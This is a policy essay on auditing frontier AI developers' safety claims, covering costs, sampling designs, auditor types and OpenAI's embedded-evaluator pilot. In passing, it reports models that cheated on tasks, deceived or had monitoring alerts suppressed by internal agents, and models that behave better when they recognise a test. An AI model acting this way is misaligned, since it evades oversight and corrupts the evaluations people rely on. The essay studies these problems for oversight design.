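On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, according to the National Law Review, each company should monitor its models and have an internal team check that monitoring. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

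The accord has no legal force, though its structure would suit a serious audit law. It sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and gives no standards for the auditors' methods or independence. The companies don't have to publish the results. An executive who approves an overoptimistic assessment therefore has little to fear from the accord, unless the board acts on the auditor's report.

The text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law. A company that expects this might take its early audits more seriously, since they could become the model for a binding rule. The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, may add to that expectation, but it is not yet law, so regulators cannot use it to punish a false assessment.

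### Federal testing and the missing standard

The American government had already shown that it could stop a release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary testing programme for the most capable models. The essay *What Should Be Done* argues that the programme worked like a licence. The administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The essay's author, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, says the essay does not represent OpenAI's view.

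These restrictions could cost a developer far more than a fine under SB 53, and the government had used them within weeks. But according to the essay, not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval. Its author also doubted that the government had the expertise to write a good standard. Staff at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period.

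In August, the White House decided not to publish its updated testing framework. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, writes that this kept the criteria, the covered companies and the results from the public. In June, developers apparently could not work towards the testing standard. By August, the companies under test may have known the criteria, but outsiders could not judge whether the standard was any good.

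An unknown standard weakens the incentive to be accurate because a penalty works only if honest developers can expect to avoid it. Suppose a blocked release costs a developer $500m, and the government blocks 60% of models for reasons that no developer can predict. A developer then loses $300m on average whether it understates its model's risk or reports it accurately. In the deterrence condition, d equals a, so a developer that understates the risk still comes out $100m ahead.

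If officials rely on what developers admit, developers can have an incentive to hide dangers. Suppose officials block 80% of models whose developers report a dangerous ability and 40% of the others. Reporting such an ability then costs the developer an extra $200m on average. A clear standard could reverse this incentive by allowing dangerous models that have adequate safeguards and blocking any model whose developer can't support its claims.

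Developers also need to know which safety work regulators will take into account. If a blocked release would cost a developer $500m, cutting the chance of a block by one percentage point is worth $5m, enough to justify a $3m trial with novices. But a developer that doesn't know whether officials care about biology, cyberattacks or the theft of model weights may spend the $3m on the wrong test, or on lobbyists.

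Some uncertainty can be useful, about the rules as well as the test questions. A cautious developer might do more testing than a clear rule would require, provided it believes that better evidence improves its chances. Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. This would be a sensible limit on secrecy.

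*What Should Be Done* made the critics' bleakest forecast, that officials would refuse every broad release until they had a standard. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 to the public, so either the forecast was too pessimistic or the government now has a standard it is satisfied with. Without seeing the government's criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's assessment became more convincing or the government became more lenient.

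### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other security incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

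The alleged gap between OpenAI's words and its conduct is central to the case. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that it had trained and tested models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. His office also says the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

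The suit rests on general legal grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, in this case a risk to public safety. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

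OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta's office, which had served a subpoena in September, says the company has not answered its detailed questions. The state has filed a complaint but has yet to prove its allegations.

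A lawsuit like this could have severe consequences for OpenAI, and a court can compel the company to hand over records. But this lawsuit followed a public attack, and a false assessment that leads to no visible harm is unlikely to prompt legal action. Suppose 2% of false assessments lead to an incident that brings a lawsuit, and the state always wins. To deter a developer that gains $100m from a false assessment, its total loss from a lawsuit would have to exceed $5bn. If an audit programme caught one in ten false assessments, a penalty of just over $1bn would be enough.

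An auditor can also ask a narrower question than a court, which is whether a claim matched the evidence on the day the developer made it. She can ask this even if the model has caused no harm. The California case combines that question with others, such as whether the testing was too dangerous, so OpenAI could lose on nuisance even if some of its safety claims were accurate.

The lawsuit could also discourage disclosure. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other developers may publish fewer weaknesses if each one can become evidence in court. A standing audit power could reduce this risk by including leniency for self-reported faults, as the EPA's policy does.

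### New York City's little-used power

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a power achieves when the authority rarely uses it well. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers who use certain automated tools to choose among candidates must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

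Complaints were a weak trigger from the start, because candidates rarely know which software ranked them and so have little basis for complaining. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints in about two years.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one suspected violation. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17. If all 17 were real and included the department's single case, the department had found about 6% of them.

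These were suspected violations, so the true rate of detection may have been higher. Even so, with a detection rate of 6% and a fine of $1,500, the expected penalty for a repeat violation is $90 at a company that the city reviews. Most employers could expect less, because the city was unlikely to review them. An employer that knew these figures would have little financial reason to pay for a careful audit.

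The Comptroller's check is a good model for AI. He repeated a sample of the regulator's work and compared the results, as a regulator should do with companies' work. The European Court of Auditors, which examines how EU bodies do their jobs, could check the AI Office in a similar way by having other experts re-evaluate a few models the office had cleared. If they found serious faults that the office had missed, developers would probably have noticed the office's weakness too.

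## Does re-evaluation mean paying for the same work twice?

The *double-cost problem* is the objection that re-evaluation spends more money and expert labour, and adds delay, to repeat work already done. If a developer spends $5m on testing a model and reports the results accurately, a reviewer who reruns every test spends another $5m to reach the same conclusion. A second look was worth the money in New York, where the Comptroller found many suspected violations that the city had missed at the same companies. But most repeats of competent work will find nothing. The objection is harder to answer when the threat of review deters errors, because reviewers then find fewer errors to justify their spending.

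### What the second round uses up

Evaluation needs specialists who understand both AI and a field such as virology. There are few of them, and a month one spends confirming a known result is a month not spent looking for unknown dangers. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, written when AI safety testing was a smaller field, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimated the staff it would need within one to three years if the risks proved serious. They estimated that expert red-teaming of a single model would take 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month. They gave the same range for tests of harmful tendencies such as deception, for studies of how people use the model, and for studies of its effects on society. The four together come to 40 to 400 person-months, or $0.8m to $8m if a month of an expert's time costs $20,000. Stein and colleagues call their estimates rough.

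The developer's staff also have to set up access and answer questions, and the company has to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's outside assessors can get source code, training data and saved versions of its models when an evaluation needs them. Each person with that access adds to the risk of a leak. Developers and their employees may also disagree about what to tell evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

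Delay can cost more than everything else combined. In the earlier example, launching two weeks early was worth $100m, or about $7m a day, so holding a model back for one day costs more than repeating the $5m assessment. Holding it back for four weeks would cost $200m. American environmental reviews have a similar imbalance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a government estimate that an environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2m but took 1,675 days on average.

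### What the published prices cover

Most published prices are for *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that measure one ability and cover only part of a safety assessment. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a well-known set of programming tasks costs several hundred dollars, while a more demanding set cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing one AI agent on PaperBench, which requires reproducing 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. A public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000.

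These prices usually cover a single run, which is poor evidence of reliability. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% in one run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Hugging Face estimates that running the $40,000 comparison eight times would cost $320,000.

Tests of dangerous abilities can cost much more to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who was considering a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for such flaws. Buying 20 of them for a test would therefore cost $1m to $2m. A reviewer who reused the finished test would avoid that expense, so a repeat is often cheaper than the original, but the reviewer would also inherit any mistakes in the test.

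Cost figures for a whole safety assessment are scarce. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggested that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and in time would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". Together with the staffing estimates, this makes $5m per model plausible, but only as an illustrative figure.

A developer with annual revenue of $20bn takes in $5m in little more than two hours. Evaluators have far less to spend:

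- The British science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66m for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and plans £60m a year until 2029/30. This covers the whole institute, including its research.
- Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11m for the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a request to raise it to $28m for 2027. The $11m would pay for two $5m assessments if the centre did nothing else.
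- AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, had raised $7.5m and wanted $13m to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.
- Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $600,000 for computing. That would pay for 15 comparisons like the $40,000 one, but for fewer than two if each test had to run eight times.

Academic groups often have even less money, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that the rising price of running benchmarks burdens small groups. High prices therefore also reduce the unofficial checking that a regulator would otherwise get for free.

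### A threat costs less than a finding

Paying for re-evaluation can deter developers from misreporting and reveal something new about the model. For deterrence, developers only need to see a real chance of review while writing their assessments, so most reviews never have to take place. But a review has to be carried out to find anything new, such as a danger the developer overlooked.

Checks on honesty and new tests are also best done at different times. A review after launch can still deter false claims without delaying the release, but if it uncovers a serious danger, people have already been using the model. A regulator could therefore leave most checks on honesty until after launch and use the scarce weeks before it for new tests.

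Suppose developers write ten safety assessments a year, each based on 100 equally expensive tests that together cost $5m. The regulator could repeat every test for $50m a year. It could give each assessment a 20% chance of being repeated in full, which would cost $10m a year on average. Or it could repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the tests in every assessment, which would cost $5m a year. The table shows how likely each option is to rerun a test whose result the developer has distorted.

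| Design | Average cost | If the developer distorted 1 test | If it distorted 20 tests | What the design misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | $50m | 100% | 100% | Flaws in the tests themselves |
| Repeat 20% of assessments | $10m | 20% | 20% | Everything in about eight assessments |
| Repeat a tenth of every assessment | $5m | 10% | 90% | Most isolated distortions |
| Combine the two cheaper designs | $14m | 28% | 92% | Most isolated distortions |

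The reviewer may still miss a distortion when she reruns the test, so the chance of detection is somewhat lower. Whether it is high enough to deter the developer depends on the penalty and the developer's gain, as in the deterrence condition.

A partial repeat works well against a developer that inflates many results, but nine times out of ten it misses a developer that falsifies a single crucial result. Fully repeating a random sample of assessments is better at catching a single falsified result. Combining the two designs costs $14m rather than $15m, because the assessments drawn for a full repeat don't need a partial one as well. That is $36m less than repeating everything, enough to pay for seven new assessments of different dangers.

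Some tests are hard to repeat in part. A tenth of a 1,000-question quiz is a useful sample, but a tenth of a trial with 20 novices is only two people, so the regulator would have to repeat the whole trial or skip it. If it always chose the cheap quizzes, developers would soon notice. Setting up access also costs money for every model. If it cost $300,000 each time, partial repeats for ten models would cost $8m instead of $5m.

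Choosing assessments at random makes the regulator's yearly costs unpredictable. If each of ten assessments has an independent 20% chance of being reviewed, there is an 11% chance that the regulator reviews none of them in a given year and a 3% chance that it reviews five or more. The regulator could promise exactly two reviews a year, but if it had used both by June, developers that launched in autumn would know they wouldn't be reviewed. If it could instead carry over unspent money from years with few reviews, it could keep the random draws and use that money in years with many.

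### When the second test adds nothing

Suppose the developer's evaluation and the reviewer's each miss 20% of dangers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same danger 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they share every blind spot, both miss it 20% of the time, and the second evaluation adds nothing. Most pairs of evaluators are probably somewhere in between. If the reviewer misses 60% of the dangers that the developer missed, together they miss 12% of all dangers.

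Whether a second evaluation is worth its cost depends on how much the reviewer's misses overlap with the developer's. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and catching the danger avoids $1bn of harm. If the errors are independent, a second evaluation costs $5m and avoids $16m of harm on average. With the 60% overlap, it avoids $8m. It costs more than it saves if the reviewer misses more than 75% of what the developer missed.

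Two evaluators can miss the same problem if they use the same faulty test. Hugging Face notes that in the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Everyone who ran that version would have counted the same undeserved passes in their scores.

Another is to stop the model too early. Evaluators control costs by limiting the number of *tokens*, small pieces of text, that a model can read or write during a task. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that each model would complete 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Two evaluators who both stopped at 2.5 million would agree on about 2 hours, and their agreement would seem to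 confirm an estimate that a higher limit would have raised.

A higher limit is expensive. Hugging Face gives a price of $15 per million tokens for text fed into Claude Opus 4.1, an older model. At that price, an attempt using 50 million tokens would cost $750, compared with $37.50 for one using 2.5 million. With $37,500, a reviewer could repeat the developer's 1,000 short attempts or make 50 long ones, and she would probably learn more from the long ones. But she may not have that choice. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single, capped connection to the model, so they run out of capacity before finishing a large evaluation.

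Evaluation awareness is harder to fix with money. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when somebody is evaluating them. Suppose a model ignores its instructions in 5% of ordinary tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Evaluators would measure a rate of about 0.5%. If ten laboratories repeated the test, they would get a more precise estimate of 0.5%, but the rate in ordinary use would still be 5%.

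Cheating by a model can also mislead the developer and the reviewer in the same way. If both use the same scoring program, and it counts cheats as real solutions, both will overstate what the model can do. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A second evaluation is therefore most useful when it differs from the first in its methods, token limits or kind of evidence. Evaluators told NPR that outsiders can think of new ways to probe a model. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors seem to avoid much duplication. ITPro reports that one assessor, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Another, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and OpenAI's interventions. These records are especially useful against evaluation awareness if they come from ordinary work, because the model then has less reason to suspect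 a test.

Repeating a developer's safety test can deter lies even if it reveals nothing new about the model's dangers. An honest rerun will probably expose an invented score, however badly the test measures danger.

### Can regulators make it cheaper?

A regulator can concentrate its reviews on the models that could do the most harm. If four of the ten models are much more capable than the rest, it could give each of those four a 40% chance of review and the other six about 7% each, at the same average cost of $10m. The less capable models should keep some chance of review because a developer whose model was just below the cut-off would otherwise face no threat. The cut-off should depend on something that outsiders can verify, such as the computing power used in training, to avoid a repeat of Boeing's classification of MCAS.

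Detailed logs would make some reruns unnecessary. Hugging Face complains that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark because the others have published only a final score. If teams published detailed records in a shared format, the next team could start from the existing runs and spend its money on something new.

METR's widely differing time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from scoring the same attempts in different ways, so a reviewer with the logs could have discovered the disagreement without rerunning the model. But a reviewer can't tell from logs what a model would have done with more tokens, and the developer may have left something out of them. A sensible compromise would be for the reviewer to read the logs for every model and rerun a random tenth of the tests to check that the logs are genuine. Where the logs contain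 dangerous biological advice, the developer could show them to the reviewer without publishing them.

Software can also cut the number of runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The savings would be smaller for an evaluator who had planned fewer runs.

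Early stopping is riskier when a single success would be alarming. A model that completes a dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average has a 78% chance of failing all of the first 50. AISI's tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, but finding rare successes still takes many attempts.

*EarlyEval* saves money by predicting how an agent's attempt will end before it is over. On three benchmarks, it largely preserved the agents' success rates and ranking, even for agents it had not seen before. This is useful for comparing products, but a safety reviewer wants to know whether a new model can do something that earlier models never managed, and predictions based on earlier models may be least reliable for that question.

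The most expensive tests are generally the hardest to shorten. Hugging Face reports that researchers have made simple question sets 100 to 200 times cheaper while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The best savings for agent tests are a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for shortening tests that involve training a new model.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to do much of the compliance work, including running evaluations and compiling reports. They suggest that some regulations should take effect only once AI can do most of this work cheaply. That would reduce the burden on developers, but the most dangerous models might arrive before the regulations take effect. If a developer uses its model to evaluate that model's successor, the two could also share blind spots.

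Secure hardware could replace some repeat tests with a much cheaper check. A chip with a protected area can run a program and sign a record of what it ran, which is called *attestation*. For a safety test, the record would contain the result and digital fingerprints of the model and the test program. A reviewer could verify the signature in seconds and compare the model's fingerprint with that of the version on sale. As long as the chip's protection held, the developer could not change the result without invalidating the signature.

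The signature would show only that this program produced this result with this model, not that the test was good. The developer could still run the test ten times and publish the best result, unless the hardware also kept a count that the developer could not reset. Attestation could therefore replace a rerun meant to catch invented scores, but not a new test. It would be little help with a trial of human novices, because most of the trial takes place away from the chip.

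Governments could also accept each other's reviews. If three authorities each repeated a $5m assessment, they would spend $15m in total. Two of them could save almost all of their $5m by relying on the third, but they would give up two extra chances to notice a danger. If each evaluator missed a danger 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. Developers might also prefer the most lenient authority if its approval counted everywhere. The authorities could instead accept each other's results on routine tests and each design new tests in the field it knows best.

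### Who pays, and can small developers afford it?

Donors, taxpayers and developers currently share the cost of outside review. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that AI companies have given it access and tokens. It otherwise relies on donations. Its own spending understates what its reviews cost because the companies provide some of the most expensive inputs free. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call the funding of independent assessors brittle and unsustainable.

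Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Fees make the companies that create the risk pay for checking it, though they don't make a review cheaper. They can also affect the reviewer's independence, depending on who controls the payment. If each developer paid for its own review, a company with a turnover of $20bn would hardly notice a bill of $5m, but one with a turnover of $50m would lose a tenth of its turnover because it was randomly selected. A levy on turnover would be fairer. If the companies covered by the law had a combined turnover of $100bn, a levy of 0.01% would raise the $10m needed for the random reviews, and the small company would pay $5,000.

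Businesses have long objected that mandatory audits would hurt small firms most. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by the American government agency NTIA, summarises the arguments for and against them. A centre at the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another group replied that audits were cheap compared with developing the system. Both were discussing AI systems in general, so neither claim is strong evidence about the most capable models. But O'Keefe and Frazier also note that large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups, and a levy would not fully solve this. If two engineers have to spend a month answering a reviewer's questions, a company with thousands of staff can easily spare them, but a start-up with ten employees loses a fifth of its workforce.

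It would be better to base exemptions on what a model can do than on company size, because a small company can release a dangerous model. A start-up that adapts a larger company's model could rely on the existing review of the original and pay for new tests only where its changes might matter. For a start-up with six months of cash left, a four-week delay would probably be a bigger threat than any of these fees, so a review after launch, wherever the risk allows, would help it most.

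## Who should carry out the review?

A levy can stop the developer from controlling the reviewer's fee, but it doesn't settle who should do the review. Government bodies, state-licensed private auditors, non-profit evaluators or insurers could do it. An outside organisation can also send *embedded assessors*, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Reviewers need the independence, skill and access to detect a wrong assessment, enough staff to make a check likely, and some power to impose consequences for a bad finding. The deterrence condition suggests comparing the options on these points.

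| | Independence | Skill | Access | Capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government body** | From the developer, but not from politicians | Uneven | Can demand it where the law allows | Set by its budget | Fines and release bans |
| **Licensed auditor** | Weak if the developer picks and pays | Can hire specialists | Set by law or contract | Grows with demand | Can refuse a certificate |
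| **Non-profit evaluator** | No profit motive, but needs invitations | Often high in one field | Whatever the developer grants | Small | Publicity |
| **Embedded assessor** | Strained by daily contact | Often high | The deepest | A few people per company | Usually publicity |
| **Insurer** | Pays for its own mistakes | Good at pricing familiar risks | A condition of cover | Grows with premiums | Dearer cover, or none |

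### Which audits need a public body?

Stein and colleagues propose a three-step method based on nine high-risk industries. They first separate audits of a company's governance, its security and its models, then split each audit into designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, so different bodies can do different parts.

The first step of the method is to judge how critical each part is. A part is more critical if the possible harm is severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the developer's claim is costly to verify. Highly critical parts should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints. For the less critical parts, the second step is to identify who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could acquire them cheaply. The third step is to assign each part to a suitable auditor.

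For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially *white-box* tests, which require access to the model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and security under public oversight. They could also run *black-box* tests, in which the tester only sends requests and reads the answers. In the invented biology case, a private firm could repeat the virology quiz, and a government laboratory could examine the version without safeguards.

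A public body can audit a few large companies itself, but it needs private help when there are many audits to do. Stein and colleagues think the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff even if there are few developers. At $20,000 a month for each expert, the $11m budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would pay for about 46 experts for a year.

The method shows how other industries divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure the quality of those industries' audits. They give aviation as an example of an industry where public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts of an audit. Yet the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, so a public body's formal role can be a poor guide to who checks the work.

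The best argument for a government reviewer is that it can demand evidence and block a release, which no private reviewer can do without the state's help. The main objection is that politicians control the reviewer's budget and may have their own reasons to favour or punish a developer.

### Private auditors and the market for approval

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to do much of the auditing, because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do it alone. Their four *AI Assurance Levels* indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. Level 2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the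 baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The broader view could catch errors that a model test cannot, such as the missing biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A favourable finding about a developer's filters would expire if the developer later loosened them.

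Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI. They know this work well, but their employers could gain from more demand for it.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would give private bodies even more responsibility. Under her proposal for *regulatory markets*, the government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that supporters believe these regulators would understand the technology better than an agency, and that competition would keep their standards up to date.

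California's SB 813 applies a similar idea. It lets developers earn protection from lawsuits over harm by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The Institute for Law & AI states that the bill failed this session, but Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the governor had signed it. Another Californian measure, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct.

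Other governments are trying weaker or broader versions. Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

Under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier, which can lower standards even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers would each independently approve a doubtful assessment 30% of the time. A developer with a randomly assigned verifier has a 30% chance of approval. If it can consult all five and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 83%. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent this, but random assignment, which was part of the Gujarat reform, is simpler.

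Legal protection makes a lenient certificate even more valuable and weakens the developer's own reason to look for mistakes.

### Would insurers do it better?

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers that underestimated the risk would lose their own money paying claims, whereas auditors can keep their fees even if their conclusions later prove wrong.

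Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $1bn of insurance, and the developer says there is a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The insurer needs a premium of at least $10m to break even. If the true chance is 5%, it needs $50m, so an insurer that believed the developer and charged $10m would lose $40m a year on average. It could easily justify spending $5m on its own tests. A rival insurer could attract customers with easier checks, but it would bear the resulting losses.

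The developer still gains $40m a year if the insurer believes its low estimate. To deter this, the policy could let the insurer refuse a claim if the developer misrepresented its tests. But that would leave victims without insurance money, so the law might instead make the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

Insurance is least useful for the largest harms. Like a developer with limited assets, an insurer that owes at most $1bn has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds that sum. It also has few past claims to learn from, and would learn little about the risk from years without a catastrophe.

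Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. Mandatory insurance also works only where courts would hold the developer liable. If SB 813 protects a developer from most lawsuits, the insurer would expect few claims and have little reason to inspect the developer.

### How to pay an auditor who finds nothing

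If someone other than the developer pays the auditor, they still have to decide what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying a bounty for each fault the auditor catches can fail. In its model, auditors and AI companies gradually adopt whichever strategies have the highest payoffs, while a government wants good audits but can't tell them from bad ones in advance.

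Suppose a thorough audit costs $500,000 more than a superficial one and catches 60% of misstatements, while the superficial one catches none. Suppose also that the government pays the auditor $3 million for each misstatement caught. If 40% of developers misstate their results, a thorough audit earns the auditor an average of $720,000, which more than covers the extra cost.

But once developers know which auditors are thorough, they report accurately to those and misstate their results only to the others. Nobody earns a bounty, because the thorough auditors have no misstatements to find and the superficial ones don't look for any. The thorough auditors are then $500,000 worse off for each audit. Bova and colleagues warn that this can stop auditors from investing in better methods.

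They recommend paying auditors for every audit unless the government finds that the auditor missed something it should have caught. Suppose the fee is $2m. A thorough auditor keeps the full fee because its clients report accurately. If all of a superficial auditor's clients misstate their results, and the government discovers 30% of the misstatements the auditor missed, that auditor loses an average of $600,000 per audit, so thoroughness is more profitable.

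If the government discovered only 20% of the faults the superficial auditor missed, the auditor would lose $400,000 but save $500,000 in costs. The scheme therefore needs someone to recheck a substantial share of the auditors' work. It also needs a penalty for false findings, since an auditor who loses money only by missing faults may report a fault whenever it is unsure. The results come from a mathematical model and still need testing on real auditors.

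### Assessors inside OpenAI

Non-profit evaluators have more practical experience of testing advanced models than most auditors, but their main weakness has been a lack of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking a model once it is finished is too late. A model can cause harm while the company uses it internally, as in the Hugging Face attack. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a model test doesn't examine.

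In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They differ a good deal in scope:

- Apollo has the broadest brief. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
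- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work, which seems fair.

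Apollo's terms are the best documented. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI gives Apollo access only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. It chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

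Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects its findings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

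This rule is less restrictive than it seems. Formal confirmation turns a casual remark into a company statement, which a regulator could later hold against OpenAI if it proved false. But if an employee describes a dangerous test that left no records, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them.

Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) says OpenAI hired Apollo but does not mention a fee. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments.

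Researchers quickly objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scopes and said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and an assessor who can't see ordinary conversations may not know what to ask about.

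OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Both points are reasonable for a pilot, but narrow access limits the conclusions the pilot can support.

By December, Apollo was also complaining about the access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that talks were continuing. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither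 side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

Outsiders can't settle that dispute without knowing what Apollo asked for. But if Meinke is right, Apollo cannot test all its claims. Evidence from one part of training might show what OpenAI rewarded there, but not whether models misbehaved during months of internal use. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Under OpenAI's voluntary programme, that result would not automatically stop a release or trigger stronger safeguards.

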